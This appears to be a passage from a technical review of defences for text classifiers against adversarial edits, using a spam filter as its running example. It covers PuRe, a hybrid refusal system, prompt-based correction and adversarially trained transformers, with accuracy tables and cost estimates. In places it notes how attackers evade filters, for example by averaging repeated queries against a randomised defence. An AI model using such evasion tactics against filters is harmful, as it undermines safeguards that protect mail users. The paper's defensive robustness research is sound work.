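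The shortage of labels remains the main difficulty, because He and colleagues, like Howe and colleagues, fine-tuned their classifiers on 20,000 labelled examples per task. New attacks on the same 128 messages don't teach a classifier about kinds of spam missing from those messages. Even with plenty of labels, adversarial training isn't always the stronger choice. Raman and colleagues' prompting method beat earlier versions of it.

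### Removing the strongest direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, change how the classifier represents a text and never show it an attack. Their method, PuRe, works on the output of the network's last layer, where each token is a list of d numbers. For a text with n tokens, these lists form a table X with n rows and d columns. PuRe finds the direction v in which the rows are largest overall, and removes that part from every row:

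$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv)\,v^{\top}$$

For example, if a text has two tokens with the values (3, 1) and (3, −1), the strongest direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which eliminates the large value the tokens share and keeps the difference between them. The classifier then combines the tokens into one representation of the text, using a form of attention with no trainable parameters.

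The researchers argue that common words tend to line up with the strongest direction, which gives attackers a predictable target. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately. On the SST-2 film reviews, removing the direction raised BERT-base's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3 per cent to only 10.3. Changing how the tokens are combined raised it to 16.1, and doing both raised it to 30.4. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1 to 90.9.

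They also compared running times on MRPC, the set of sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing. In the next table, PGD and FreeLB are adversarial training methods with five attack steps, and DNE mixes synonyms into the input and combines several predictions. Times are relative to standard fine-tuning, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | Training time | Prediction time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
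|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 2.3 |
| PGD | 3.3 | 1.0 | 84.1 | 9.9 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 1.0 | 85.5 | 11.5 |
| DNE | 2.5 | 3.0 | 73.0 | 22.0 |
| PuRe | 1.2 | 1.1 | 82.2 | 17.2 |

PuRe resists attacks better than either form of adversarial training and takes less than half the training time. If the message filter uses RoBERTa-large, which needs about ten minutes of processor time a day, PuRe adds one minute. But all five classifiers do far worse than a coin flip under this attack, so none of them would stop a determined attacker.

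Part of PuRe's gain may not be genuine. To save time, PuRe estimates the strongest direction with a randomised method. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4 to 24.5 per cent on SST-2 and from 17.2 to 3.9 per cent on MRPC, where the undefended classifier scored 2.3. The researchers suggest that randomness makes the classifier harder to attack by making its behaviour less predictable.

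TextFooler depends on comparing the classifier's scores before and after small edits, so random variation in the scores could mislead it. An attacker could reduce that variation by sending each version of the text several times and averaging the scores. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, points out that some alternatives to adversarial training that need less computation appeared to work but failed against stronger attacks. A builder who tries PuRe should therefore test it against attacks that repeat their queries.

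PuRe also helps newer kinds of model less. On a small Qwen2.5 model, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent and made almost no difference under two other attacks. Removing the three strongest directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained on standard datasets with thousands of labelled examples. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so customers of a paid service can't use it.

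### Refusing suspicious inputs

A classifier can also decline to answer when it suspects an attack. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, combine three versions of Llama-3-8B. One uses PuRe. Another states whether it is sure of its answer, after training on examples of questions it could and couldn't answer. The third measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer, using the entropy

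$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary. H is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more tokens. If H is above a threshold, the system rejects the input.

A small network, the selector, uses 31 measurements from the text and the three models to choose one of the models. The tests covered fact-checking (FEVER), questions that need several pieces of evidence (HotpotQA), and questions about common sense (CSQA) and social situations (SIQA). The attacks used typos and synonyms. The table gives results on attacked inputs, in per cent.

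| | FEVER | HotpotQA | CSQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, accuracy | 24.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| PuRe version alone, accuracy | 76.3 | 76.3 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Combined system, accuracy when it answers | 89.4 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
| Combined system, inputs refused | 81.1 | 90.0 | 86.5 | 96.8 |
| Combined system, right answers as a share of all inputs | 16.9 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 3.0 |

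The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows that the single PuRe model is far better than the combined system for classifying attacked messages correctly. The combined system is accurate when it answers but refuses most attacked inputs, while the PuRe model answers all of them and is right about three quarters of the time. The PuRe model also uses fewer resources.

Refusing can still be useful if an attack is itself a reason to block a message, but the filter also refuses ordinary mail by mistake. The combined system refused 14 per cent of ordinary inputs on FEVER and 22 per cent on HotpotQA, though less than 1 per cent on the other two sets. If 98 per cent of the filter's messages are ordinary and it refuses 14 per cent of those, it holds back about 137,000 legitimate messages a day, which would take more than 1,100 hours to read at half a minute each.

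The selector's results may also be too optimistic. Abouzaid and colleagues list the change in meaning between the original and the attacked text as one of the selector's 31 measurements. A deployed filter couldn't calculate that change because it never receives the original.

Every input must go through all three models before the selector can choose. The version that reports whether it is sure needs a second pass to do so, so the system makes at least four passes. For the message filter's traffic, four passes of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 18 hours of processor time a day. One rented processor at $48 a day could handle this if traffic were steady, but it would have little spare capacity for busy periods.

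The entropy check adds almost no computation on its own, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. However, it misses typos, the kind of edit a spammer is most likely to make. On average, typos raised the entropy by 0.12, while synonyms from TextFooler raised it by 0.55. Yet typos cut the undefended model's accuracy on FEVER much further, to 11.7 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent for TextFooler.

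### Correcting the message, or reasoning about it

An owner who uses a commercial language model can't retrain it but can change the prompt. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, have the model repair the text before it answers. The method, RoP, has two stages:

1. The builder takes sample questions, damages them in known ways and shows a language model the damaged and original versions side by side. The model writes an instruction for turning one into the other, and the builder uses that instruction to correct each new question.
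2. A language model writes a second instruction from corrected questions and their answers. The builder combines this instruction with worked examples to get the final answer.

Mu and colleagues tested RoP mainly on reasoning questions, not text classification. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic questions. "Step by step" means chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With a standard prompt, the model scored 84.3 per cent on undamaged questions.

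| Damage to the question | Standard prompt | Step by step | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant information added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

RoP did best against every kind of damage, but most of its advantage over step-by-step reasoning comes from the last row. Reasoning helped with damaged spelling but not with irrelevant information, which the model may have used in its calculations.

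Some of these gains probably reflect better arithmetic rather than greater resistance. On one of the six sets, MultiArith, the model scored 96.3 per cent with step-by-step reasoning on questions with scrambled letters, but 90.5 per cent with the standard prompt on undamaged ones. Reasoning must therefore have improved its arithmetic. To separate the two effects, a tester would also need scores for reasoning and RoP on the undamaged questions. Classifying a message takes less calculation than solving a word problem, so reasoning may help a filter less.

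The test was also an easy one for RoP, because the correction prompt came from examples with the same five kinds of damage as the test questions, and nobody searched for edits that would defeat it. RoP would probably do little against Dynamic Deceptor, whose rewritten messages may contain no errors to correct.

Correction is expensive on a paid service because the model has to write out the whole message. At the assumed prices, reading each of the message filter's messages twice costs $400 a day, and writing the corrected versions costs $1,000. The total is seven times the original $200, before counting the instructions and examples. On the owner's hardware, writing 100 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model adds about 0.7 seconds.

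Reasoning costs even more, at $3,000 a day for the 300 tokens per message assumed earlier. Using it only for the most doubtful 5 per cent of messages would cut this to about $150 a day, plus a small amount to reread them. However, this approach has the same weakness as running extra prompts only when the first gives an uncertain result.

Correcting "Fr3e pr1ze" makes it easier to understand but removes evidence that somebody is trying to evade the filter, so the filter should also keep the original spelling. Giving the second stage both versions would cost another $200 a day. A simple program that replaces look-alike characters would correct some of these spellings for almost nothing.

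### Training once for many tasks

The proposals so far defend one classifier at a time. Kumano considers whether a developer could train a single model against attacks and let other people reuse it. A user would adapt it to a new task by putting a few ordinary labelled examples in the input, with no further training and no attacked examples.

Kumano proves that this can work for a simplified family of tasks. Each input is a list of d numbers:

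$$x = y\,U a$$

The label y is +1 or −1, and a is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread in every task. U is a rotation that differs from task to task, so the model has to infer from the demonstrations which directions predict the label. The attacker may shift the input to be classified by less than the length of the mean of a, but may not shift the demonstrations.

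The proof shows why ordinary training fails here. Suppose the entries of a are independent, and that entry i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ. The best classifier for ordinary inputs gives it a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ. The best classifier under attack uses

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where τ grows with the strength of the attack. For example, take one entry with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10. On average, the two entries then contribute equally to the decision, but a shift in the second counts ten times as much as the same shift in the first, so an attacker gains most by changing the second. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.1, and the classifier relies mostly on the first.

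The model in the proof is a linear transformer, a simplified language model without the non-linear steps of a real one. The proof assumes at least as many layers as there are different noise levels among the directions that carry signal, although a two-layer model came close to the lowest possible error in an experiment with ten noise levels. After adversarial training on T tasks, and with N demonstrations of a new one, the model's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as

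$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

apart from constant factors. Both T and N have to grow for the bound to approach zero. A model with ordinary training never reaches the lowest possible error, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, unless there is only one noise level or no attack.

Resisting attacks also takes more demonstrations. To get within the same fixed distance of the lowest possible error, a model needs one demonstration for ordinary inputs and a number proportional to √d under attack. The same square root appeared in Carmon and colleagues' simplified model.

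If the constant were 1 and each text were represented by 4,096 numbers (d = 4,096), the filter would need 64 demonstrations. They would add $12,800 a day to the bill at the assumed token price, or $1,280 with a 90 per cent caching discount. But nobody knows the constant or the appropriate value of d for real text.

In the experiments on artificial data, where each input was 100 numbers, a ten-layer model came very close to the lowest possible error after training on 40,000 tasks with 100,000 demonstrations each. That is far more demonstrations than anyone could put in a prompt, but the error had already fallen a long way with fewer. The image experiments used six-layer transformers closer to those used in practice and tested them on classes that didn't appear in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two collections of photographs.

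| Training | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4 | 27.6 | 78.0 | 23.8 |
| Adversarial | 67.0 | 52.8 | 74.6 | 62.4 |

The gains under attack are large, but so is the loss on ordinary Tiny ImageNet pictures. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm there only when attacks make up at least 29 per cent of the inputs, compared with 8 per cent on Caltech-256. Kumano also proves that some loss of clean accuracy can remain in the simplified tasks even with unlimited data.

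None of this evidence comes from text. The attacker in the proof shifts a list of numbers by a limited distance, whereas a spammer changes whole tokens and can rewrite an entire message. Real classification tasks also differ from one another by more than a rotation. Kumano acknowledges that the tasks in the proof share a common structure, and that nobody yet knows how useful the approach would be at the scale of modern language models.

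Sharing the training might not save much money either. Suppose ordinary pretraining costs $1 million and adding eight attack steps to every update costs another $5.3 million. Split among 1,000 tasks, the extra cost is $5,300 each, while five rounds of adversarial training for the 7-billion-parameter message filter cost about $36. About 150,000 tasks would have to share the extra cost to bring it below $36 each.

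The stronger argument for sharing a model is that it could reduce labelling. Adversarial training for one filter takes little computation, but the published tests used thousands of labelled texts. If a shared model remained resistant to attacks on real messages, its developer would supply those texts once, and each new user would need only the demonstrations.
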